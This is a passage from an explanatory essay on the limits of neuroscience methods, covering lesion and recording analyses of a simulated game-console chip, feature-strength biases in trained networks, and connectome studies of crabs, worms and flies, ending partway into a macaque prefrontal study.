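To study correlations, they recorded 64 transistors with roughly average activity during the first tenth of a second of *Space Invaders*. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed the transistors switched independently was badly wrong about how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong coordination in groups of neurons, and often hope to use it to learn how the neurons interact. The chip's transistors produce this pattern even though they interact in a very simple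 way, so the pattern reveals little about the interactions behind it.

Neuroscientists also measure local field potentials, which combine the electrical activity of many neighbouring cells. Jonas and Kording imitated these by averaging the switching in small regions of the chip and smoothing the result over time. The regions had different rhythms, and power fell as frequency rose, roughly as it does in brain recordings. Neuroscientists have interpreted such rhythms as clues to how brain regions compute and communicate. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of whatever instructions are running, and their frequencies are weak evidence of where information goes.

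They then applied Granger causality to the regional averages to look for influences between regions. This method tests whether a region's activity can be predicted better from its own past and another region's past than from its own past alone. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers for *Pitfall*, and for *Donkey Kong* it falsely indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder. Someone who didn't already know the chip could not have told which of these results were correct.

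The last method used every transistor at once. Jonas and Kording arranged the activity in a table $X$, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and looked for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product is close to it:

$$X \approx WH$$

The rows of $H$ are a few patterns of activity over time, and $W$ gives the amount of each pattern in each transistor. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results. They then compared the patterns with 25 known signals. One pattern closely followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

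This analysis picked up the clock, but Jonas and Kording recognised it only because they had a list of signals to check against. Without the list, they could not have told its regular rhythm from the irrelevant regional rhythms. The patterns also didn't show what the clock was timing. Since each transistor's activity is modelled as a weighted sum, the method cannot express a rule such as "copy the number if the decoder has selected this register".

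### Why there is no *Donkey Kong* transistor

Jonas and Kording also damaged the simulated chip. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on, and checked whether the chip still got as far as drawing the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference. For 1,560 it stopped all three games, for 200 it stopped two, and for 186 it stopped only one. (These published figures add up to one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors.)

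Suppose that damage to one of the 186 transistors stops only *Donkey Kong* from starting. This would not show that the transistor's job has anything to do with *Donkey Kong*, because a game is a list of instructions in memory, and no part of the chip is reserved for any game. Inferring such a connection would be much like concluding that a brain area is for recognising faces because damage to it impairs only face recognition.

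A general-purpose part can produce this result. For example, the transistor might belong to an adder, and forcing it on might make the ones column carry every time. In that case 3 + 1 still comes to 4, because the binary sum 011 + 001 carries out of the ones column anyway, but 2 + 4 comes to 8. The damaged chip adds two odd numbers correctly and gets every other sum wrong by 2. If *Donkey Kong* needs a sum like 2 + 4 to find its next instruction, it goes to the wrong place in memory and never draws a frame. The other two games start normally if they add only odd numbers before the first frame, or if their wrong sums don't matter that early. The transistor does the same job in all three games, which differ only in whether a wrong carry stops them from starting.

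The label also depends on which games the experimenters try. If they added a fourth game that needed 2 + 4 to start, the transistor would no longer be specific to *Donkey Kong*. Neuropsychologists often look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only one ability and damage to another part impairs only a different one. Finding one would not prevent the error, because one faulty transistor can stop only *Donkey Kong* while another stops only *Space Invaders*. The 1,565 transistors with no effect are not necessarily useless either. Some may matter later in a game or in other programs, and others might have stopped a game if the experimenters had forced them off instead of on.

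### Is the comparison fair?

Many neuroscientists thought the comparison was unfair. Jonas recalls in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* that when he presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience said they'd had the same idea years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains vary in their responses, have backup circuits, and have been specialised by evolution for particular tasks. He added that a chip can run any program, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware", because learning changes the connections.

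Variable responses and backup circuits make a brain harder to analyse than a chip, so they are no reason to trust the methods more on brains. If another circuit takes over after a lesion, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the damaged part did nothing. The point about software is more persuasive. Every program uses the same hardware, so *Donkey Kong* has no transistors of its own, but evolution or learning may have dedicated a brain circuit to one task. If so, researchers will learn more from damaging it. How serious the lesion error is in a brain therefore depends on how specialised the damaged part is, which researchers would have to establish in some other way.

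In Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*, Sejnowski also proposed the converse experiment. Engineers use a logic analyser to work out how chips function, but it would fail completely on a brain. This shows that a method can be good for one kind of system and useless for another. But the mistake about brightness can happen in any system where a third factor, such as the stage of a game or an animal's movements, affects both the activity and what the researcher compares it with.

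Jonas and Kording's standard of success may also suit chips better than brains. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* observes that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the one engineers draw for a processor. If it doesn't, a method that found no such hierarchy in a brain would not have missed anything.

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends testing the methods on artificial networks instead, since these resemble brains more closely and experimenters can still observe and change everything in them. Lindsay sees an advantage in the fact that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Researchers who already understand a system may credit a method with a finding that came from their own knowledge, and this may have happened with the discovery of the clock signal.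 Lindsay would use a method to form a hypothesis about the network and then test that hypothesis with new experiments. A system that is already understood is still useful for showing that a method fails, because prior knowledge should only have made success easier.

Another objection is that starting up three games is a poor set of behaviours to study. Jonas and Kording largely agree, writing that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same mathematical operation at every step. With the faulty adder, for example, an experimenter who ran programs that only added pairs of numbers would soon notice that the chip added two odd numbers correctly but gave a total 2 too high for any other pair, and could infer that the ones column always carried. Neuroscientists can't usually isolate an operation this way, because even a simple laboratory task also involves attention,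 perception and movement. The objection therefore explains why the lesions on the chip were uninformative, but it also applies to many lesion studies of brains.

A researcher with ideas about computation would also do better than one who simply collected data. In Rutt's interview, Krakauer says that one probably could not recover the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing from recordings alone. He advises studying behaviour first, and would use recordings and wiring diagrams to check hypotheses. Jonas and Kording likewise say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors have them. A one-bit adder has three inputs, counting the carry from the previous column, so there are only eight input combinations to check. That works for a machine built from familiar parts, but there are vastly more candidate models of the brain, and someone still has to think of the right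 one.

### Strong signals and important ones

Artificial networks can also provide a test with a known answer if researchers decide in advance what the network must compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 ones and zeros. Each network had two outputs. One had to report an easy feature, the value of a single input. The other had to report a hard feature, whether an odd number of four other inputs were ones:

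$$f_{\text{easy}} = A \qquad\qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2$$

The remaining inputs were irrelevant. After training, the networks reported both features perfectly for lists they had never seen.

The experimenters then examined the last layer before the outputs. They predicted each unit's activation from the value of one feature and measured how much of the layer's total variance that feature explained. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually responded more to the easy one.

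The hard feature can affect the output just as much as the easy one because the final weights can amplify its weaker signal. Suppose that the easy feature shifts a layer's activity by 3 either way, and the hard feature shifts it by 1 either way along a separate axis. If both values of each feature are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total variance. But if the output layer multiplies the easy feature's signal by 1 and the hard feature's by 3, both outputs receive a signal of the same size.

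Lampinen and colleagues checked that the trained network used both signals. They could reverse its answer about one feature for every item by pushing the activity along the direction associated with that feature, and this didn't change its answers about the other feature. Smaller pushes were enough for the hard feature, as expected if its signal was weaker.

The easy feature dominates partly because networks learn it first, and it is largely readable even before training. Its share of the activity then keeps growing while the network learns the hard feature. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

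The rest of the explanation is that a network can compute the hard feature in several ways. In the simpler problem of deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it can check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". These methods give the same answer but use different intermediate signals, so the activity that contributes to a hard feature can be spread over many patterns that don't individually match the answer. To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by all possible combinations of the four relevant inputs. A large gap remained if the network had learned both features together, but the gap disappeared if it had learned the hard feature first.

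In one kind of image network, however, shape dominated the activity although colour was easier and the network learned it sooner. Randomly switching off units during training, a common technique, slightly reversed the usual bias in some of the small networks. Rarer features also tended to have weaker signals than common ones of the same difficulty. The strength of a signal therefore depends on the network's design and training history as well as on what the network computes.

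This is a problem for any method that looks for the largest patterns in activity. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions along which activity varies most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one, which needed at least four directions.

*Representational similarity analysis* compares two systems by the distances between their responses. The researcher measures how different each system's activity is for every pair of stimuli, then checks whether the same pairs are far apart in both systems. In the example with shifts of 3 and 1, where the network computes both features, two stimuli that differ only in the hard feature are 2 apart, two that differ only in the easy feature are 6 apart, and two that differ in both are about 6.3 apart. In a network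 that computes only the easy feature, these distances might be 0, 6 and 6, which correlate almost perfectly with the first set (0.998). In a network that computes only the hard feature, they might be 2, 0 and 2, and the correlation is −0.44. The network that computes both features looks nearly identical to the easy network and unlike the hard one, although it shares one task with each. Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. They also found that networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar even to one another.

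Regression has the same weakness. Researchers often judge a model of the brain by how much of the variance in recorded activity they can predict from it. If the small network were the brain, a model that represented only the easy feature would explain over half the variance, and one that represented only the hard feature would explain about a twentieth. Researchers also commonly treat the accuracy with which one person's brain activity predicts another's as the best a model could achieve, and the remaining variance as noise. But some of that variance may arise because people compute the same thing in different ways. Networks trained on several easy tasks matched networks trained on several hard tasks better than the hard-task networks matched each other. An easy-task network could therefore reach the supposed limit without being able to do any of the hard tasks.

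It is uncertain whether brains favour simple features in this way, because they probably learn by different rules and have to save energy. But movement can strongly drive neural signals even during tasks that are about something else, so a large signal in a brain recording may not be the one that matters for the task.

In principle, a system could hide its computations much more thoroughly. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a system calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step produces another encrypted number, which decrypts to the correct result for that step. An observer without the key would find no readable representation of the numbers, even though the system was using them correctly. Such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason to expect simpler formats in brains and trained networks.

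Interventions can confirm that a signal matters, but researchers usually intervene on signals they have already found, so they may neither find nor test a weak one. A strong intervention on one signal can also hide the contribution of others and make that signal look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the known signals account for all of it. In the small network, this would quickly show that a signal had been missed, because the easy feature has no effect on the second output. It is much harder to describe all of an animal's behaviour.

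## What wiring diagrams explain in the crab, the worm and the fly

A *connectome* is the wiring diagram of a nervous system. It lists the neurons and their synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Jonas and Kording could simulate their chip perfectly from its wiring diagram because they knew the rule that every transistor follows. A connectome doesn't include such a rule, and it leaves out how readily each neuron fires, how strongly each synapse acts, and how both change with experience. Research on crabs, worms and flies shows that how much these omissions matter depends on the animal and on what one wants to explain.

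### The crab's stomach rhythm

In crabs and lobsters, a small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion controls the muscles of the stomach. In the crab it generates two rhythms, as *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis* explains. The faster one, the pyloric rhythm, starts with three pacemaker neurons: one anterior burster (AB) and two pyloric dilators (PD). They fire together in bursts, and each burst inhibits the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and a group of pyloric (PY) neurons. When the inhibition wears off, the LP and PY neurons rebound and fire their own bursts, LP before PY, and then the pacemaker neurons fire again.

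A wiring diagram of this circuit explains why the followers fall silent during the pacemaker's burst, much as a diagram of the knee-jerk reflex explains the kick. It doesn't explain why LP fires before PY. The pacemaker inhibits each follower through a fast synapse and a slow one. LP's inhibition comes mostly through the fast synapse and PY's mostly through the slow one, so LP recovers sooner and fires first.

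Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how precisely an animal has to set such strengths. They simulated a simplified circuit with three cells (a merged AB/PD pacemaker, one LP and one PY) and seven inhibitory synapses. The three synapses onto PY could each have one of six strengths, and the other four could each have one of five. The strengths ranged from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which is enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. There were also five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in their ion channels, the pores that let electrical current through a cell's membrane. Prinz and colleagues simulated every combination:

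$$6^3 \times 5^4 \times 5 \times 5 \times 6 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

About 4 million of these circuits (20%) produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, including the length of the cycle and of each burst. In 452,516 circuits (2.2%), all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

These successful circuits had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of the model neurons. Six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real animals. Prinz and colleagues illustrate two circuits with almost identical rhythms, although every synaptic and membrane property they show differs at least threefold between the two.

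Neuroscientists use the term *degeneracy* when different physical arrangements produce the same behaviour. It resembles the multiple realisation of addition in a child and a cash register, except that these circuits have the same kinds of parts in almost the same arrangement and differ only in the quantities. Even when Prinz and colleagues applied a stricter standard, selecting circuits that were within 10% of one another on all 15 features, the strengths of most synapses still varied over their whole range.

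Circuits with the same synapses can also behave differently. In one set of simulations, each synapse had the same strength in all five circuits, and only the neurons' own properties differed. One circuit produced the normal rhythm. In the other four, two cells stayed silent, the bursts were irregular, PY skipped every other cycle, or PY fired before LP. So even a connectome that gave the exact strength of every synapse would not be enough to predict the rhythm.

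More recent simulations gave similar results. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a 2025 study, made 100 different models with similar rhythms and then disturbed them. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own properties, which a connectome does not record. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* used simpler model neurons. Among circuits whose bursts all came in the same order, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their permitted range.

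These models probably exaggerate how much an animal's circuit can vary and still work. Prinz and colleagues required each model circuit to work under only one set of conditions, but a real circuit has to keep working when chemicals called neuromodulators change its cells and synapses. They acknowledge that this could rule out many of their model circuits.

### Why an average circuit can fail

Modelers often measure each property in several animals and build a model from the averages. Degeneracy can make this method fail even for a single cell, as Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002) showed in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*. They made 2,000 model neurons with randomly chosen amounts of five ion channels. Of these, 164 fired exactly one spike per burst, but a model neuron with the average channel amounts of those 164 fired three spikes per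 burst.

The explanation involves two of the channels, a sodium channel that starts each spike and a potassium channel that ends it so that another can begin. A second spike needs plenty of both, so neurons that fire only one spike are short of sodium channels, potassium channels or both. On a graph of the two amounts, these neurons form an L. One had a sodium value of 400 and a potassium value of 20, and another had 50 and 100. Their average, 225 and 60, is a moderate amount of each and lies in the corner that the L leaves empty. The average of all 164 neurons, 283 and 38, was also outside the L.

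Averaging did work for neurons that fired several spikes per burst, giving a model that fired the right number of spikes. But researchers can't tell whether averaging will work by measuring sodium channels in one group of animals and potassium channels in another, because the L-shaped pattern appears only when they measure both in the same cell. Golowasch and colleagues also found variation in real neurons. Across 22 preparations of one identified crab neuron, three potassium conductances each varied about three- to fourfold.

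The explanation that a pacemaker inhibits followers, which then rebound at different speeds, maps onto parts and causes in every normal animal, so it passes Kaplan and Craver's test for a mechanistic explanation. A model with one particular set of numbers might not match any animal. As with Watt's governor, one can also explain how the parts keep the rhythm going without treating any burst as a representation.

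### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. To map them, John White and colleagues cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each neuron from one slice to the next. They published the map in 1986. Other researchers have since mapped more worms. OpenWorm's *Randi et al. 2023* lists both White's map and a 2021 set by Witvliet and colleagues as the anatomical basis for later work on how signals travel.

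Researchers had the map for decades, but it did not explain the worm's behaviour. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly tested how well the map predicts one neuron's effect on another. They bred worms in which every neuron contained a protein that activates the cell under purple light and another that glows more brightly when the cell is active. They held 113 worms still, activated one neuron in the head every 30 seconds, and watched how the other neurons responded.

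They tested 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons this way, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs (6%), activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. This number is a minimum, because the strict statistical test left many pairs undecided. Some of these effects may be indirect, since a signal could reach the second neuron through others.

To find out what the wiring predicted, Randi and colleagues simulated the network with synapse counts from the anatomical maps. They used gene activity to estimate which synapses excite and which inhibit. The simulation had some success. Pairs that it predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more than the rest. But it was poor at predicting the size of the responses, which the researchers scored with the standard measure

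$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum(\text{measured}-\text{predicted})^2}{\sum(\text{measured}-\text{mean})^2}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response for every pair scores 0. The wiring-based prediction scored below 0, so it was less accurate than guessing the average.

The crab research suggests that the simulation might have had the right wiring but the wrong connection strengths. Randi and colleagues therefore let the strengths and signs of the connections change to fit the measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but was still poor. Their fitting method relied on simplifying assumptions, so some other choice of strengths might still work, but the poor fit makes it more likely that some signals travel by routes missing from the map.

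### Signals outside synapses

Neurons can also communicate by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. Many of these chemicals are short proteins called neuropeptides, which neurons store in packets called dense-core vesicles. An anatomical map does not show this *extrasynaptic* signalling, because the sending and receiving cells need not touch.

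Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot release these packets normally. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than it predicted those of normal worms, but still badly. They also found 53 pairs in which one neuron affected the other in normal worms but had no detectable effect in mutants. These pairs probably depend on extrasynaptic signals. There are likely to be more, because the test would miss any pair that also communicates through synapses.

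The neuron RID, for example, has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, and the simulation predicted that activating it would not affect three kinds of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. In normal worms, all three responded strongly. In the mutants, the responses shrank or disappeared. All three also carry receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

In the worm, some neuropeptides produced responses within a second, about as fast as the other connections in the study, although biologists had usually thought of neuropeptides as slow signals that adjust how excitable other neurons are. A neuropeptide can also reverse the effect expected from a synapse. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but excites it because of a peptide.

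Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped this wireless network by working out which neurons make each peptide and which have a receptor for it. According to The Transmitter's *Plugging invisible gaps in the synaptic connectome*, the map is much denser than the synaptic one, and its best-connected neurons include some that nobody had thought especially important. But a matching peptide and receptor show only that two neurons could communicate, and stimulation is still needed to find out whether they do.

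The added genes slowed Randi and colleagues' worms to less than a fifth of normal speed, and the worms could not move during the recordings. Diffusing signals may also matter less over the longer distances in a mammal's brain. Even with these caveats, the results contradict the prediction from anatomy, since many pairs with direct synapses showed no effect and RID affected cells to which it has no direct connection.

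The measured responses also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. That makes the atlas useful for simulation, but it records which neurons affect which others, not what their activity represents. Recent worm models explain more about particular behaviours. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025), the neurons for forward movement settle at higher activity than those for reversing when nothing stimulates the network, which would bias the worm towards crawling forwards. A more ambitious model, BAAIWorm, combines detailed neurons with a simulated body, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital copy of the worm's nervous system.

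### The fly's compass

A fruit fly keeps track of which way it is facing, even in the dark, when it can do so by registering its own turns. The cells responsible, called compass neurons or E-PG neurons, have branches in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure near the centre of the brain. Neighbouring cells correspond to neighbouring headings, and together they cover a full circle.

In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman imaged these neurons in flies that walked in place while a visual scene turned around them. At any moment the activity formed a single bump, which spanned about 82 degrees of the ring when the fly saw one bright bar. When the fly turned, the bump moved around the ring by a corresponding amount. It stayed in place when the fly stopped and persisted in darkness. Kakaria and de Bivort note in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (2017) that when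 the fly saw two competing landmarks, the bump locked onto one and only occasionally switched.

Theorists had proposed a circuit with these properties, called a ring attractor, decades earlier to explain cells in mammals that fire when the animal faces a particular direction. An *attractor* is a state, or set of states, towards which a system's activity settles. In this circuit the states form a ring, one for each heading. Each cell excites cells with similar headings, which sustains the bump, and inhibits the rest, which prevents a second bump from forming.

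A small example shows how this works. Imagine eight cells, with preferred headings θ spaced 45 degrees apart. Each cell receives a constant input of 1 as well as input from the others, and its activity r settles where

$$r_i = f\Big(1 + \sum_j w_{ij}\,r_j\Big), \qquad w_{ij} = \cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) - 0.5$$

The function f turns negative totals into zero, as in the artificial networks described earlier. The weight w is 0.5 from a cell to itself, about 0.2 between neighbours, −0.5 between cells 90 degrees apart and −1.5 between opposite cells. One stable pattern has activity of 3.4 in one cell, 1.7 in each of its neighbours and zero elsewhere. The middle cell receives 1.7 from itself, 0.7 from its two neighbours together and the constant 1, which adds up to its activity of 3.4. The cells 90 degrees away receive a negative total and stay silent. Each weight depends only on the difference between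 the two cells' headings, so the same pattern is stable around any of the eight cells. With these weights, the bump can also be stable anywhere between two cells. When it is halfway between them, for instance, both have activity of 3.4 and the others are silent.

The circuit also has to move the bump when the fly turns. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* identified a second population, the P-EN neurons, that does this:

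1. Compass neurons under the bump excite P-EN neurons in another structure, the protocerebral bridge.
2. The P-EN neurons send signals back to the ring, but to a position slightly to one side of where the signal came from. One set shifts it clockwise and the other anticlockwise.
3. When the fly turns, the set for the appropriate direction becomes more active than the other, and excites the cells just ahead of the bump.
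4. Those cells become active, inhibition silences the cells at the trailing edge, and the bump moves.

The operation is addition. The circuit adds each turn to the heading it already holds, and the result wraps round after 360 degrees.

### Moving the bump and checking the wiring

Imaging shows that the bump tracks heading, but the ring might maintain the bump or simply reflect a signal from elsewhere. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to activate compass neurons at a chosen point on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one disappeared. After they switched off the light, the new bump stayed and moved as a natural one would. This is the behavior expected of a ring attractor, in which any position should be stable and inhibition should allow only one bump at a time.

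Kim and colleagues inferred from such experiments that the circuit combines local excitation with widespread inhibition. As *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019) notes, this was a claim about how cells influence one another, not about which cells have synapses with which. From 2020 onwards, electron-microscope maps of the fly's brain let researchers check the anatomy. *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* describes the circuit's main parts as compass neurons, P-EN neurons and P-EG neurons, which provide the excitation, and Delta7 cells, which provide the inhibition. Their connections run through two differently shaped structures but together form a functional ring. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* concludes that the circuit has both the connections and the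 activity of a ring attractor.

The map does not explain everything about the compass. If the cosine in the eight-cell example is 5% too strong or too weak, the bump can rest at only eight headings and slides to one of them from anywhere else. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations* shows mathematically that a very small network can hold a continuous range of headings, but only if it is carefully tuned. Synapse counts are too crude to show whether a fly's circuit is tuned that carefully. The map also cannot show which landmark goes with which part of the ring, because experience strengthens some of the connections that carry signals about visual landmarks to the compass and weakens others.

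The wiring diagrams themselves are uncertain. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) found that two reconstructions of the wiring can differ about as much as two flies do, and that these differences can cause trained models of the circuit to fail.

But the basic ring seems to be essential. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, compared models using the fly's real wiring with models whose connections had been rewired. Such comparisons are often unfair, because modellers adjust the unmeasured properties until the real wiring works and then use the same settings in the rewired models. Liu also adjusted these properties separately for each wiring. For the compass, only the real pattern of connections kept a persistent bump under every method of comparison.

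### Why the compass is easier to explain

The fly's compass is unusual in having a representation, an operation and a wiring diagram that fit together. One reason is that it represents a single quantity, heading, which has a simpler structure than an odour or a word. Heading is an angle that returns to its starting value after a full turn, so a ring is a natural way to store it.

The physical layout of the fly's ellipsoid body also matches the heading, so researchers can see the heading by looking at which part is active, without training a classifier. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* points out that the equivalent cells in mammals are spread over several brain regions. Their activity is consistent with a ring attractor, but nobody has been able to measure the connections between them. The attractors proposed in monkey cortex are no easier to check against wiring.

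The theory also came first, so researchers knew to look for local excitation, wider inhibition and cells that shift the bump. Jonas and Kording had no comparable theory to test. Artificial networks provide some independent support for the ring model. *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* trained a network to track heading, and the network developed compass units and two kinds of shifter unit. The compass units excited others with similar headings and inhibited those with opposite headings.

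The bump is also a much better candidate for a representation than the arms of Watt's governor. The engine's speed is always there to move the arms, whereas the bump keeps a record of heading after the landmark has gone. That record can be wrong, for example when errors build up in darkness. The fly uses it to steer. In 2019 Jonathan Green and colleagues artificially rotated the bump in flies that were holding a straight course, and the flies turned in the direction that would bring the bump back to where it had been, as they would if they were comparing it with a stored goal. The bump therefore carries information about heading and guides behaviour as a stand-in for it, which should meet Bechtel's criteria for a representation and perhaps even Ramsey's. Egan could still call "the bump stands for heading" a gloss on a causal process, but that gloss explains why these flies turned the wrong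 way.

The compass is more complicated than the knee jerk, but it can still be explained with the kind of circuit drawing Krakauer finds satisfying. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* uses the ring attractor as an example of a theory compact enough to work through in one's head, since one equation accounts for both the cells' tuning and how the animal tracks its own movements. The drawing doesn't show where the fly wants to go or why.

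### Running the whole fly brain

Researchers can now also simulate the fly's entire brain from its wiring. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model in which every neuron works the same simple way, adding up its inputs, gradually losing charge, and firing when it reaches a threshold. The model had one free parameter, the strength per synapse, which they set so that sugar would activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model then predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of these predictions.

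Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, extended this approach to 172,433 neurons in the fly's brain and nerve cord (its equivalent of a spinal cord). They kept Shiu's settings and fitted nothing. Before running the model, they wrote down what should happen in 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew. The model behaved as expected in seven. For example, sugar activated the mouthparts, bitter tastes suppressed that response, and cells that detect approaching objects activated the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers escape. None of the seven worked when they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs.

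A pathway usually worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's input. The exceptions help identify what the wiring diagram lacks. The giant fibre did not activate the motor neuron for jumping, because in a real fly the two have an electrical connection that the wiring diagram leaves out. Adding one by hand solved the problem. Some steering neurons turn a walking fly by reducing activity on one side of the body. In the model these neurons had the wrong effect at first, because the other neurons were silent and activity cannot fall below zero. The reductions appeared once the other neurons had some background activity. Most outgoing synapses of the protocerebral bridge, which contains part of the compass circuit, are inhibitory, so activating it produced no response in other regions for the same reason.

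Minnick and colleagues also put the network in a simulated body and released it among walls and sources of odour. The simulated fly reached 95% of the sources, against 18% with shuffled wiring. A hand-written rule chose the direction of each turn by comparing the odour on the two sides, and the network supplied a single number that determined whether the fly approached or avoided the odour. The fly stopped finding the sources when the researchers removed the mushroom body, a region involved in learning about odours, and found them again when they then set the number by hand. The experiment therefore shows that the real wiring carries an odour signal to the right output neurons, but not how a fly works out which way to turn.

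In a real fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons. In the model it activated 68%, and most of those kept firing without any odour. Punishment therefore had the same effect whether or not a particular smell was present, so the model could not learn to avoid that smell. Reducing the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value fixed both problems, but nobody could have worked out that figure from the wiring diagram alone.

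Liu's study includes a similar warning about the mushroom body. In a model that had to learn which odours came with reward and which with punishment, the real connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons gave better memory than shuffled ones, by 0.09 on a scale of accuracy. This held even when Liu adjusted the settings for each wiring separately. But when Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from real flies, the shuffled wiring did better by the same amount. The result depended on what share of the active Kenyon cells belonged to one subtype. Imaging suggests that the share is about 44%, and at that value the model with the real wiring could not learn the task. Flies do learn such associations, so the failure must come from the model, not the fly's wiring.

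## How populations of neurons choose between colour and motion

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps primates follow rules and ignore distractions. Unlike the fly's compass, it has no layout that makes its workings easy to see. Nobody has a wiring diagram of it, and most of its neurons respond to several things at once, so neuroscientists often explain it by the joint activity of many neurons. They disagree about whether such an explanation is complete without an account of which cells do what.

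### One display, two questions

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaque monkeys to answer either of two questions about a patch of red and green dots. Some of the dots drifted in a common direction while the rest moved at random. The shape and colour of a mark at the centre of the screen indicated which question to answer. The monkey earned a reward for looking at the target that matched the main direction of movement in the motion context, or the more common colour in the colour context. The experimenters varied the two signals independently, so motion often indicated one target and colour the other. Over more than 280,000 trials, both monkeys mostly followed the relevant signal and ignored the other.

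According to a common theory of attention, the brain filters out the irrelevant signal in the visual areas, before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. To test this, the researchers recorded from neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements.

The firing rate of a typical neuron depended on some mixture of the coming choice, the motion, the colour and the context. A few neurons responded to only one of these, but they did not form a separate group, so researchers could not sort the neurons into motion, colour and choice cells and diagram the connections between these types.

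Signals that are mixed in each neuron can still be separated by combining neurons. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second on average. Its rate goes up by 5 if the monkey is about to choose right and down by 5 if it is about to choose left. It also goes up by 5 if the dots drift right and down by 5 if they drift left. A second neuron has the same average rate and responds to the choice in the same way, but to motion in the opposite way. If the first neuron fires 20 times a second, the monkey might be about to choose right while the dots drift left, or the reverse. But the sum of the two rates depends only on the choice (50 for right, 30 for left), and the first rate minus the second depends only on the motion (10 for right, −10 for left).

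### Building a state space

One can plot the two firing rates as a point on a plane, with one axis for each neuron. This plane is a *state space*, and the sum and the difference are two directions in it. With hundreds of neurons the space has hundreds of dimensions, but the principle is the same. Mante and colleagues found the useful directions as follows:

1. They averaged each neuron's activity over trials of the same kind. Most of the neurons came from different recording sessions, and the researchers combined them as if they had been active together.
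2. They used principal component analysis to reduce the combined activity to 12 directions, and discarded the rest as noise.
3. They calculated how strongly each neuron's firing depended on choice, motion, colour and context. Each of these four sets of numbers defines a direction, and the researchers adjusted the directions to make them perpendicular.
4. They plotted the activity along these four axes at successive moments, which gives a path through the space.

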